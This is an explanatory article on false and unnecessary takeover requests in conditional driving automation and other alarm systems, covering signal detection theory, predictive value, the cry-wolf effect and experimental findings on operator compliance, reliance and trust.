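# False and unnecessary takeover requests and their effects on operator trust and compliance

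## What false and unnecessary takeover requests are, and why they are common

A takeover request is a signal from an automated system that the person must resume control. Most research on these requests concerns cars that drive themselves only under some conditions. A request may be unneeded because the sensors registered an obstacle that did not exist, or because a real hazard went away before anyone had to deal with it. People who have received many such requests may respond late, or not at all, to one that matters. Researchers call this fall in compliance the cry-wolf effect, and its size affects how sensitive designers can make a system that hands back control. Pilots and plant operators work with alarms that raise much the same problem.

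### Conditional automation

Conditional automation is Level 3 on the SAE J3016 scale, the usual grading of driving automation. A Level 3 car drives itself within set conditions, and the driver is no longer its moment-to-moment backup, as the motoring site Carscoops explains in *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026). The driver may do something else, such as watch a film, but must be able to drive again at a few seconds' notice. Manufacturers are still bringing such cars to market. General Motors will start its eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

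*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems on motorway-type roads, calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The trigger can be a planned event, such as the exit on the driver's route, or an unplanned one, such as road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. When the demand begins, the car must suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in displays. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is meant to reduce the danger and may bring the car to a standstill.

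With a milder signal, the monitoring request, the person only has to watch the situation and be ready to take over while the automation keeps control. A collision warning differs from both because it reaches someone who is already driving. Much of the theory of false requests comes from research on collision warnings and industrial alarms, and parts of it need adjusting for a person who has spent the last ten minutes looking at a screen.

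### The four outcomes

Engineers usually describe a warning system with signal detection theory, which classifies each moment by whether the situation needed a person to act and whether the system issued a request. A hit is a request issued when the person was needed, such as when road works close the lane ahead. A miss is a failure to issue a needed request, such as when fresh asphalt covers the lane markings and the car keeps steering without alerting the driver. A false alarm is a request issued when no human action was needed, which can happen when the software mistakes a radar echo from an overhead sign for a stationary vehicle. Correct silence, when no request is needed and none is issued, makes up most of any journey.

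The detector's hit rate is the share of moments when human action is needed in which the system issues a takeover request. Its false-alarm rate is the share of moments when no human action is needed in which the system issues one. Both depend on the request threshold, which is the level of estimated risk, doubt or distrust at which the system issues a request. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

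For this reason neither rate alone measures how good a detector is. Signal detection theory uses sensitivity, written *d′*, to measure how well a detector tells the two kinds of moment apart, regardless of its threshold. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) describes an experiment on trust with four alerting systems that all had a sensitivity of 2.32. The system with the lowest threshold caught 91% of the events and had a false-alarm rate of 15%, while the one with the highest threshold caught 67% and had a false-alarm rate of 3%. A designer who can't improve the sensors can therefore still change both rates substantially by moving the threshold.

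### False requests and unnecessary requests

A test car might issue one takeover request because sensor noise produced a phantom obstacle on an empty street, and another because a pedestrian walked briskly to the kerb and seemed about to step out, but then stopped. An engineer scoring the car's log would count both as false alarms, because the driver didn't have to do anything in either case. But the driver would experience them quite differently, seeing no reason for the first request, while most drivers would understand the second because they could see the pedestrian at the kerb.

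Signal detection theory does not capture this difference. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, proposed a classification that does, using three dimensions from earlier work on trust in machines. Purpose is whether the designers intended an alarm in that kind of situation, process is whether the driver can understand and predict what triggers the alarm, and performance is whether the alarm is useful. Each dimension has two values, which gives eight types of alarm. Lees and Lee developed the classification for collision warnings, and the examples in the table apply it to takeover requests.

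| Type in Lees and Lee | Intended? | Predictable? | Useful? | Example as a takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Road works close the lane and the driver steers round them |
| Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | No | A pedestrian comes to the kerb and stays there |
| Incomprehensible | Yes | No | Yes | The car can no longer locate itself on a road that looks ordinary to the driver |
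| Unappreciated | Yes | No | No | A cyclist turns away before the driver has looked up |
| Fortuitous | No | Yes | Yes | A steel bridge sets off a request, as it often does, and debris happens to lie beyond it |
| Inadvertent or nuisance | No | Yes | No | The same bridge sets off a request on a clear road |
| Unforeseen | No | No | Yes | A random fault produces a request just before a real hazard |
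| False | No | No | No | Sensor noise produces a request on an empty road |

A false request is a takeover request issued when nothing in the situation required one, usually because of a detection error. This includes both the false and nuisance types in the table, since neither sensor noise nor a steel bridge requires a takeover. An unnecessary request has a visible cause that the system is meant to respond to, but that turned out not to need human action.

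Lees and Lee expected false and unnecessary alarms to affect drivers differently. Both are failures of performance, because the driver gains nothing from the interruption. A false alarm is also a failure of process, because it seems random to the driver, who learns nothing from it about how the system works. An unnecessary alarm at least shows the driver that the system reacts to the sort of thing it should react to. This reasoning implies that unnecessary alarms will damage trust less, and their simulator experiment with collision warnings supported this.

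False and unnecessary requests also have different remedies. Better sensors and software remove false requests. They do much less about unnecessary ones like the pedestrian case, because the car perceived the pedestrian correctly but didn't know what the pedestrian would do next. Suppose that one in five people who approach the kerb in that way step into the road. A car that hands over every time will issue four unnecessary requests for each needed one, even with flawless perception. If it waits until the pedestrian's intention is clear, the driver has less time to respond. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on collision warnings, treats this as the basic trade-off in the field. Earlier alerts give the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but are more often unneeded. Jones calls an alert "unnecessary" whether the sensor erred or the hazard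 went away, so readers comparing studies need to check how each one uses the word.

The distinction is weaker in conditional automation because it depends on what the driver sees, and Lees and Lee wrote about people who were already driving. A person absorbed in a film may look up after the pedestrian has turned away and see no cause for the request. The unnecessary request has then become an unappreciated one, which in Lees and Lee's scheme diminishes trust and compliance. Findings about unnecessary warnings to attentive drivers may therefore make unnecessary takeover requests look less harmful than they are. The pedestrian example also belongs to city streets. UN Regulation 157 confines the systems it covers to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists, where the nearest equivalent is something like a lorry that drifts towards the lane line and then straightens up.

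### Compliance, reliance and trust

A request can affect what people do when it sounds, what they do while the system is silent, and what they think of it. Compliance is taking the action a signal calls for when it sounds, such as taking the wheel at a takeover request. Reliance is attending to other things while the system is silent, such as reading a novel, on the assumption that silence means all is well. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) drew this distinction, and most later work on alarms uses it.

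Experimenters measure compliance by whether, how fast and how fully a person responds. In a driving simulator, they record the share of requests the driver responds to, how many seconds the driver takes to touch the wheel or brake, and how much the car slows. They measure reliance by where the driver looks between requests and how much of another task the driver completes.

These raw figures have a weakness. A driver who brakes after a warning might have braked anyway, having seen the hazard, and then the warning deserves no credit. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, dealt with this by measuring people against themselves. Their participants judged from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty, at first unaided and later with a red or green cue from an imperfect aid. From each person's hits and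 false alarms the experimenters computed a cutoff,

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\big)$$

where *z* converts a proportion into its position on the normal curve. A low cutoff means a readiness to call things faulty. Compliance is then the unaided cutoff minus the cutoff under a red cue, and reliance is the cutoff under a green cue minus the unaided one.

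In an invented example, a person working alone has 80% hits and 20% false alarms, which gives a cutoff of 0. If a red cue raises those rates to 95% hits and 50% false alarms, the cutoff drops to about −0.82, and compliance is 0.82. Compliance would be zero if the cue had not changed the cutoff.

Trust is an attitude, the person's expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation, and it is usually measured by a rating. Wiczorek and Meyer asked participants how much they trusted the system, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Trust often moves with compliance, but measuring one doesn't measure the other. A driver may think poorly of a system and still grab the wheel at every request, because ignoring the one that matters would be so dangerous. The literature doesn't always use these terms consistently. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation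 Between Reliance and Compliance*, call compliance and reliance two types of trust, and Zuniga and colleagues swap the meanings of the two terms.

### What a rational person would do

Meyer's analysis of warnings is normative, meaning that it concerns how people ought to respond to the information a signal provides. It uses two probabilities, which alarm researchers call positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV). PPV is the probability that the situation needs the person, given that the system has issued a request. NPV is the probability that the situation does not need the person, given that the system has issued no request.

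Suppose that a needless takeover costs the driver an amount *k*, in interruption and annoyance, and that ignoring a real need costs a much larger amount *L*. Let *p* be the predictive value of the request. A driver who responds loses *k* whenever the request was unneeded, an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*k*. A driver who ignores the request has an expected cost of *pL*. Responding is the better choice when

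$$p > \frac{k}{k+L}$$

Once a takeover request has sounded, how often the system's silence misleads has no bearing on what the driver should do. Likewise, while the system is silent, the driver has to weigh the chance that something is wrong anyway, and the share of earlier requests that were false is irrelevant to that judgement. Compliance should therefore depend only on the predictive value of the signal, and reliance only on the predictive value of silence. Experiments have since tested whether people separate the two this cleanly. A meta-analysis by Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, broadly found that each behaviour rose with its own predictive value.

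*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a further consequence of the rule. If nothing distinguishes one request from the next, a rational operator answers either all of them or none, depending on which side of the threshold the predictive value falls. An operator who can check whether a request is valid, as a driver often can by looking through the windscreen, has a third option, but checking takes time and a takeover request leaves only a few seconds.

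Manzey and colleagues also explain why predictive value deserves more attention here than the detector's hit rate or false-alarm rate. Operators can get some idea of predictive value from experience because they see how their alarms turn out, but they can't observe the other two rates in the same way. A driver will notice that most of this week's takeover requests were false, but won't know that the car makes a request in 5% of the moments when no takeover is needed.

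### Why most requests can be false

Predictive value follows from the two technical rates and from how often the need arises. Write *N* for a moment that needs the person and *R* for a request. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(N \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(R \mid N)\,P(N) + P(R \mid \text{not } N)\,P(\text{not } N)}$$

The numerator is the share of all moments that are hits, and the denominator adds the false alarms.

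If 10 of every 1,000 moments of automated driving need the person to take over, a system that catches 99% of them and has a 5% false-alarm rate will issue an average of 9.9 needed requests and 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 false ones. Its predictive value, the share of requests that are needed, is 9.9 / 59.4, or about 17%. The remaining 83% is the false-request share. When the system issues no request, it is almost always right. Of about 941 such moments, an average of only 0.1 need the person, or roughly one in 9,400.

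The detector stays the same in the next table, which covers 10,000 moments; only the frequency of need changes.

| Moments needing the person, out of 10,000 | Needed requests | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 450 | 69% |
| 100 | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |

As moments that need the person become rarer, the number of needed requests falls. The number of false alarms barely changes, because the person is rarely needed in any row except the top one. When one moment in a thousand needs the person, about fifty in fifty-one requests are false, even though the detector is as good as before.

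The reason is easier to see when the rule is stated in odds. A request from this system multiplies the odds of a real need by the ratio of its hit rate to its false-alarm rate, 99 to 5, or about 20. If the odds were 1 to 99 before the request, they rise to about 1 to 5, and if they were 1 to 999, they rise to only about 1 to 50. Raising the hit rate to 100% barely helps. For half the requests to be necessary when the need arises once in a thousand moments, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

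Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that the probability of a collision given an alarm can be quite low, even with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that the same is true of danger warnings in general, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold is very strict. In practice, thresholds are rarely strict. Wiczorek and Meyer describe a fail-safe approach in almost all safety-related workplaces, in which designers set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible and accept that most alarms will be false.

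The 5% in the example is illustrative, since the false-alarm rate depends on what we choose to count as a "moment". A car that judged the scene once a second with a false-alarm rate of 5% would issue about 180 false requests an hour, more than buyers would accept. Rates per hour avoid this problem. If a car needs its driver once in ten hours and catches nearly every such case, half its requests will be needed only if it issues no more than about one false request in ten hours. As the automation improves and real needs grow rarer, false requests must fall just as fast to keep that proportion, so a better car may well have a worse predictive value than the car it replaces.

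Published false-alarm rates need careful comparison because they use different denominators. Lees and Lee cite a field test of a collision warning system in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles, with one warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. If the warnings include the false alarms, the false-request share was about 45%, far below the 83% in the worked example. They also cite simulations of four warning algorithms, with false-alarm rates from 14.5% to 74.6% depending on the algorithm and traffic scenario. The 71% failure rate in their own experiment is a share of the alarms drivers received (12 of 17), so it does not directly measure how many quiet moments produced an alarm.

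Unlike collision warnings, some takeover requests are planned. A request at the driver's own motorway exit, for example, is practically always needed. If a car issues many planned requests, its overall predictive value may look good even when most of its unplanned requests are false. Drivers who can tell the two kinds apart, by the sound or by knowing the route, have reason to judge them separately. The arithmetic of rare events applies fully to the unplanned requests. It also applies to switching schemes, which move control between person and machine when a measured quantity, such as estimated trust or machine confidence, crosses a threshold. If the state that a scheme is meant to catch is rare, most of its handovers will be needless unless its estimate is extremely accurate.

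Answering every request can still be rational when most requests are false or unnecessary. At a predictive value of one in six, a driver following Meyer's rule would answer every request as long as neglecting a real need is more than five times as bad as a needless takeover, which is plausible at motorway speed. At one in fifty-one, the ratio has to exceed about fifty, and neglect is less harmful if the car can bring itself safely to a stop. Drivers do not work this out at the wheel, but they do remember recent requests, most of which came to nothing. Whether that memory changes how quickly and how fully they respond to the next request is an empirical question.

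## Laboratory experiments on repeated false alarms

The classic experiments on the cry-wolf effect used threats of electric shock. In work reported in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz, a stress researcher at the University of Haifa, warned people that a painful shock was coming and then cancelled it. Each false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy, according to *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a Nautilus article on disaster warnings.

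Breznitz studied both the fear that a warning caused and what people did to protect themselves. In one version of the experiment, three successive warnings preceded the shock, and people had three minutes to act. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. They must have relied largely on what they already believed about the warnings, since they didn't wait to see how the threat developed. Breznitz thought the timing of people's decisions might explain how fear and protective behaviour were related, and used instructions to vary that timing in the next experiment.

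The proposed mechanism is a loss of credibility. People respond to a warning only to the extent that they believe it, and each cancelled threat gives them a reason to believe the next warning less. If this is right, a true alarm should restore some of the response, though perhaps not much. If people judge alarms by the share that have been true, one true alarm after nine false ones raises that share from zero to one in ten.

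Trust in other kinds of machine advice can be slow to recover. Peters and Scharlau (2025) studied people who received advice from an AI system that made classification errors. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that trust fell as the advice got worse and did not return to its original level when the advice improved. However, the experiment measured confidence in advice, and nobody had to respond to an alarm.

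### Probability matching

People who partly distrust an alarm may still answer it some of the time. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest took an all-or-none approach. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an insistent one. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation on the same research, found that urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

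Matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it is a poor policy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If a needless response again costs *k* and an ignored need *L*, a person who answers a share *r* of alarms with predictive value *p* has an expected cost per alarm of

$$C(r) = r(1-p)k + (1-r)pL$$

The cost is linear in *r*, so it is lowest at one end of the range, whereas matching sets *r* equal to *p*, which lies in between. The table gives the cost of each policy when a quarter of the alarms are true.

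| Policy | Share of alarms answered | Cost per alarm if *L* = *k* | Cost per alarm if *L* = 10*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 0% | 0.25*k* | 2.5*k* |
| Match | 25% | 0.375*k* | 2.06*k* |
| Answer every alarm | 100% | 0.75*k* | 0.75*k* |

If a missed event is ten times as harmful as a needless response, matching causes nearly three times as much harm as answering every alarm. The person avoids some needless responses but ignores three-quarters of the real events.

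Group averages can also suggest that people match their response rate to the share of true alarms when many of them do not. In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90% across groups, and the students could not check whether an alarm was true. They practised with feedback, and then the experimenters told them exactly how often the alarm had been right and wrong. By the second block of trials, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all when 70% or more were true.

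In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, those averages resemble matching, but individual students varied. Of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some of them, and three answered nearly all. The students who answered some tended to answer more than matching predicts, for example about two-thirds of the alarms when half were true. Bliss and colleagues found far more matching, perhaps because Manzey's students knew the exact odds that an alarm was true.

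Students earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whichever kind of error it was. So when fewer than half of the alarms were true, the best policy was to ignore them all, which also left more time for the other task. The students who showed the strongest cry-wolf effect were responding sensibly to these incentives. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the others were reluctant to simply ignore an alarm.

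Responses may slow quite suddenly as the share of true alarms falls. Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

### Checking an alarm, and being too busy to check

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could find out whether an alarm was true. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students did the same work but could open a menu and inspect the container. A check always gave the right answer but took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their other task. Students checked almost every alarm even when 90% were false, and none ignored alarms systematically. The experimenters had expected them to check most when half the alarms were true and to stop checking when 90% were false.

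Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only one in ten was true, but on 87% when nine in ten were true, because they then often obeyed the alarm without checking. The two kinds of error carried equal penalties, so a 10% chance of a miss was no worse for their score than a 10% chance of a needless response, but students seem to have been more afraid of misses. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have encouraged this, or that people generally find it easier to forgive themselves for following a warning than for ignoring one.

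Checking took time from the other task. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, students completed about 61 orders for chemicals on average, compared with about 75 when checking was impossible. A third experiment, with 60 students, raised the time for a full check to about 14 seconds, and students still checked most alarms. A fourth experiment added another task, and some students began to ignore alarms. When 90% of alarms were false, three of the 12 students ignored more than nine in ten. When 70% were false, checking was still the most common response.

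A heavy workload can also delay the check. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of student pilots while they flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred in the whole session. One group had an alert that made no errors, a second had one that gave three false alarms and missed one failure, a third had one that gave one false alarm and missed three failures, and a fourth had no alert.

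When the pilots were only steering, all four groups detected every failure. When a failure came while they were inspecting a target, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert detected only 42% of failures, while pilots with no alert detected 92%. In these cases, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect alert and 4 seconds for those whose alert tended to miss failures. Wickens and colleagues calculate that the pilots with frequent false alarms then spent about another 7.5 seconds checking that the alert was true.

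Three false alarms were enough to produce these delays, although the experimenters had also told the pilots which kind of error to expect. Either part of the delay would be serious after a takeover request. Manzey's results on checking are therefore somewhat reassuring only if drivers look up promptly.

### False alarms compared with misses

Lowering an alarm's threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, so designers need to know which does more harm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared the two directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge elsewhere on the screen, and pressed a key when they thought the needle had left its permitted range. The range changed every 30 seconds, and checking the needle against it took some mental arithmetic. The experimenters paid the students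 by the hour, with performance bonuses, and told them to treat the two tasks as equally important.

After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. One group worked unaided. In the other three, a synthetic voice announced failures with varying accuracy:

- The perfect aid announced all 40 failures and gave no false alarms.
- The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms.
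- The miss-prone aid announced eight failures, missed 32 and gave no false alarms.

The two flawed aids made the same number of errors, and the students knew which kind to expect. The screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their answer was right. The table of results leaves out one student in the miss-prone group whose tracking was unusually poor.

| Measure | Unaided | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
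|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection sensitivity (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Mean response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Mean response time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreement with true alerts | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with false alerts | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with silence during a failure | – | – | – | 5% |

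Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still responded to 93% of its true alerts, but they took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid. The cry-wolf effect therefore appeared more in response time than in response rate. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students were checking the gauge before responding. The checks were not very effective, since students still accepted about a third of the false alerts. They also detected failures less well than people with no aid, although they could have matched that group by ignoring the voice.

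Misses did less harm than false alarms. The miss-prone aid gave no alarm during 80% of failures, but students caught nearly all of these themselves, and their overall detection was not significantly worse than the unaided group's. When the aid did give an alarm, they responded immediately, which was appropriate because its alarms were never false.

Designers seldom have to choose between equal numbers of false alarms and misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested the effect of lowering an alert's threshold. Student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while a display warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, 12 pilots used an alert that made equal numbers of false alarms and misses. In the second, 12 others used one with a lower threshold, which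 gave four false alarms for each miss. The two alerts had similar sensitivity, with *d′* values of 1.33 and 1.54 in the basic on-off version.

The pilots with more false alarms did better. Their own detection sensitivity was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the pilots in the first experiment, and their tracking was more accurate. They responded about a second later under some conditions, but overall response times did not differ. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that later responses may have helped, because a conflict between aircraft becomes clearer as they approach each other, but they couldn't fully explain the size of the improvement. Comparing two separate experiments is also weaker evidence than randomly assigning pilots to the two alerts.

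These results conflict less than they seem to. About 70% of the alerts from Wickens and Colcombe's low-threshold system were true, compared with 40 of 72 (56%) from Dixon's false-alarm-prone aid. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems in which most alerts are false. Their pilots also got fewer misses in exchange for the extra false alarms, four instead of ten, while Dixon's students had no such tradeoff.

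False alarms and misses may also cause different kinds of harm. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment in which people spent points on protection against extreme seasons over ten seasons, with a forecast for each. According to Nautilus, people whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. This left them underprotected. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning. They therefore paid for protection they might not have needed. PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk site, reports that an experiment at the University of Washington also found that false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings.

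### Whether compliance and reliance are independent

In Meyer's analysis, false alarms should reduce compliance but not affect reliance. Dixon and colleagues tested this by measuring how well students tracked the target at the start of each trial, before any failure or alert. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students didn't need to look at the gauge until it gave an alert and could focus fully on tracking.

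The false-alarm-prone group had a mean tracking error of 243, higher than in the unaided and perfect-aid groups. It was also higher than the miss-prone group's 182, but that difference was not statistically significant. The technical report gives means of 98 for the unaided group and 131 for the perfect-aid group but describes the perfect aid as the better of the two, so these figures are probably swapped. The swap would not change the main result, since 243 is far above both.

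Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. The frequent alerts may themselves have distracted the students. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so people may come to see the whole system as error-prone without separating the two kinds of error. Or the students may have been looking at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert more quickly. Dixon and colleagues doubt this last explanation because the students responded more slowly.

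The possibility that students anticipated the alerts deserves more weight than the paper gives it. The aid gave a spoken alert in 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and twelve seconds after the start. A student who glanced at the gauge in the first few seconds may have been preparing for a very likely alert, and may still have needed longer than other students to decide whether to believe it. In that case, poorer tracking would not show that false alarms had made students trust the aid's silence less.

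The eye-tracking experiment by Wickens and colleagues avoids this problem because alerts were rare. In quiet periods, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert still spent 11.3% of their looking time on the gauges, about twice the 5.7% of pilots with the perfect alert. But the false-alarm-prone alert had also missed a failure, which gave its pilots some reason to keep watching.

Wiczorek and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in which sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, shown for two seconds each. Before each grid, a red or green cue told them whether to expect the digit. In two groups, 90% of the red cues were correct, and either 75% or 95% of the green cues were. In the other two groups, 90% of the green cues were correct, and either 75% or 95% of the red cues were. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so a miss by the cueing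 system was as easy to notice as a false alarm.

The accuracy of the red cues affected how far students followed the green ones, but the accuracy of the green cues made no significant difference to how far they followed the red ones. When 75% of red cues were correct, students made no measurable use of the green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. They did use the green cues when 95% of red cues were correct. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, report the same asymmetry in response times but no significant effect of this kind in subjective ratings.

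This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that false alarms do more damage because they are easier to notice. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to alerts even when all errors are equally visible, or that fear of missing something makes people reduce their reliance at any sign that the system is unreliable. Each comparison involved only about 30 students, so a small effect of misses on compliance could have gone undetected.

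The chemical-plant experiments suggest the opposite. In the second experiment, students checked almost none of the green lights when 98% of them were correct, even though 90% of the alarms in the same group were false. Manzey and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance are largely independent, but they did not design the experiments to detect such cross-effects.

The difference may be due to how easily participants could check the system. Manzey's students had to give up eight seconds of other work to check a green light, while Dixon's only had to move their eyes and Wiczorek's were already looking at the picture. False alarms may reduce reliance mainly where people can easily stop relying on the system. A driver who looks up from a film more often after several false requests is relying on the system less. This defeats much of the purpose of conditional automation, though it may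 also help the driver respond faster to the next request.

### Effects on trust

In a 2023 experiment, participants looked for mines with advice from both a person and an automated aid, and the aid's false-alarm rate differed between groups. The rate had no effect on trust in the aid, but people whose aid gave fewer false alarms trusted their human teammate more and became more confident in themselves as the experiment went on. The lack of effect on trust in the aid complicates the explanation, often assumed by researchers, that false alarms lower compliance by lowering trust. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a psychology dissertation, argues for that explanation.

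A second adviser may have made the aid's errors matter less, or led people to judge the team as a whole. Either way, the result concerns attitudes, and people may check an alarm more carefully without rating it lower.

Trust ratings seem to track some behaviour when people can see how well a system performs. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, 80 students judged products with the help of an aid, and half of them learned after each decision whether they had been right. Trust rose with reliance, whereas students' confidence in their own judgement had no effect on reliance. Feedback increased trust and reliance when the aid's cues were correct 90% of the time. It did not stop students from using the poorer aid, which was correct only 70% of the time and less accurate than they were on their own.

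In most of these experiments, participants receive feedback on whether an alarm was correct, but drivers often receive none after a real takeover request. A driver who takes the wheel and sees nothing unusual may not know whether the request was false or whether taking over prevented a problem. Requests that an experimenter would count as true may therefore seem false to the driver, who may then underestimate the system's accuracy.

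### Students, short sessions and frequent errors

In Dixon's experiment, an alert from the false-alarm-prone aid came about every 33 seconds for 40 minutes. At that rate, people quickly learn what to expect, and their fear of another alarm may never fade. A car, by contrast, might issue one unplanned request in several hours of driving. The experiment doesn't show whether a false request still slows a driver's response several days later, or how many weeks of good performance it takes to undo the effect.

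The experimenters told many participants about the errors in advance. Dixon's students knew which kind of error their aid would make, and Manzey's participants saw their aid's complete record. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of what strategy people choose for a system they know is flawed than of how a driver who initially trusts the car comes to doubt it.

The stakes in these experiments were small and often symmetrical. Losing two points for a missed fault is not comparable to a collision, where *L* may be hundreds of times *k*. People who ignore alarms in a points game might answer every request on a motorway, and Manzey's students were so eager to check unlikely alarms that many probably would. But nobody in these experiments got used to ignoring alarms after fifty false ones in a row. The lowest predictive value in Manzey's experiments was 10%, whereas that of a system that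 looks for very rare events can easily fall below 2%.

Students are also freer than many professionals to choose how they respond to alarms. Airlines normally require pilots to respond to every alert from the collision-avoidance system, as Manzey and colleagues point out, and chemical plants commonly have similar rules. These rules forbid probability matching, at least on paper. Private drivers have less training and supervision, so students may resemble drivers more than pilots.

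The physical response was also much simpler than a takeover. Participants sat facing the display with their hands on the controls and complied by pressing a key or clicking a button. A driver in conditional automation may have to put down a phone, find the hazard and steer around it. Time spent doubting the request adds to the time these actions take.

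## Driving experiments with false collision and hazard warnings

In a driving simulator, people respond to alarms by braking and steering in simulated traffic, which is much closer to a takeover than pressing a key beside a gauge. But most of this research concerns collision and hazard warnings, which are given to drivers who already have control. If the road ahead is clear, the driver can see that at once and safely ignore the warning. Ignoring a true warning may also do little harm, because an attentive driver has often seen the hazard already. In conditional automation, a driver who ignores a false takeover request may end up in a car that is braking to a standstill, and one who ignores a true request may not be looking at the road at all.

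Responding to a warning also takes less effort, since the driver only has to touch the brake. Both costs in Meyer's rule therefore differ from those of a takeover request, so response rates from these experiments don't apply directly to takeover requests. Comparisons between kinds of alarm are more likely to apply, and the most useful is between false and unnecessary alarms.

### Alarms with and without a visible cause

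Lees and Lee had 64 drivers, aged 20 to 35, drive for about 27 minutes along a simulated city street with a 35 mph limit. Each driver met 17 events. Twelve looked threatening but needed no response, as when a car nosed into the driver's lane at a junction and stopped. In four others, the same kinds of event turned dangerous, and the car at the junction pulled out. In the last event, a parked car suddenly cut in front of the driver. The experimenters divided the drivers into four groups of 16:

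- The accurate system sounded an alarm only for the five dangerous events.
- The system with unnecessary alarms also sounded for the 12 harmless events.
- The system with false alarms sounded for the five dangerous events and at 12 other moments, 100 metres before or after a harmless event.
- The last group had no warning system.

Five of 17 alarms (29%) were accurate in each of the two flawed systems. Half the drivers in every group also searched for phrases on a touchscreen, a task that made them look away from the road about 25 times a minute.

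Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the false ones. They slowed by an average of 3.35 metres per second (12 km/h) after an unnecessary alarm and by 0.23 metres per second after a false one. Much of this difference is unrelated to trust, because another vehicle really was in the way when an unnecessary alarm sounded. But drivers who received unnecessary alarms braked more often at the harmless events than the other three groups, who met the same events without an alarm.

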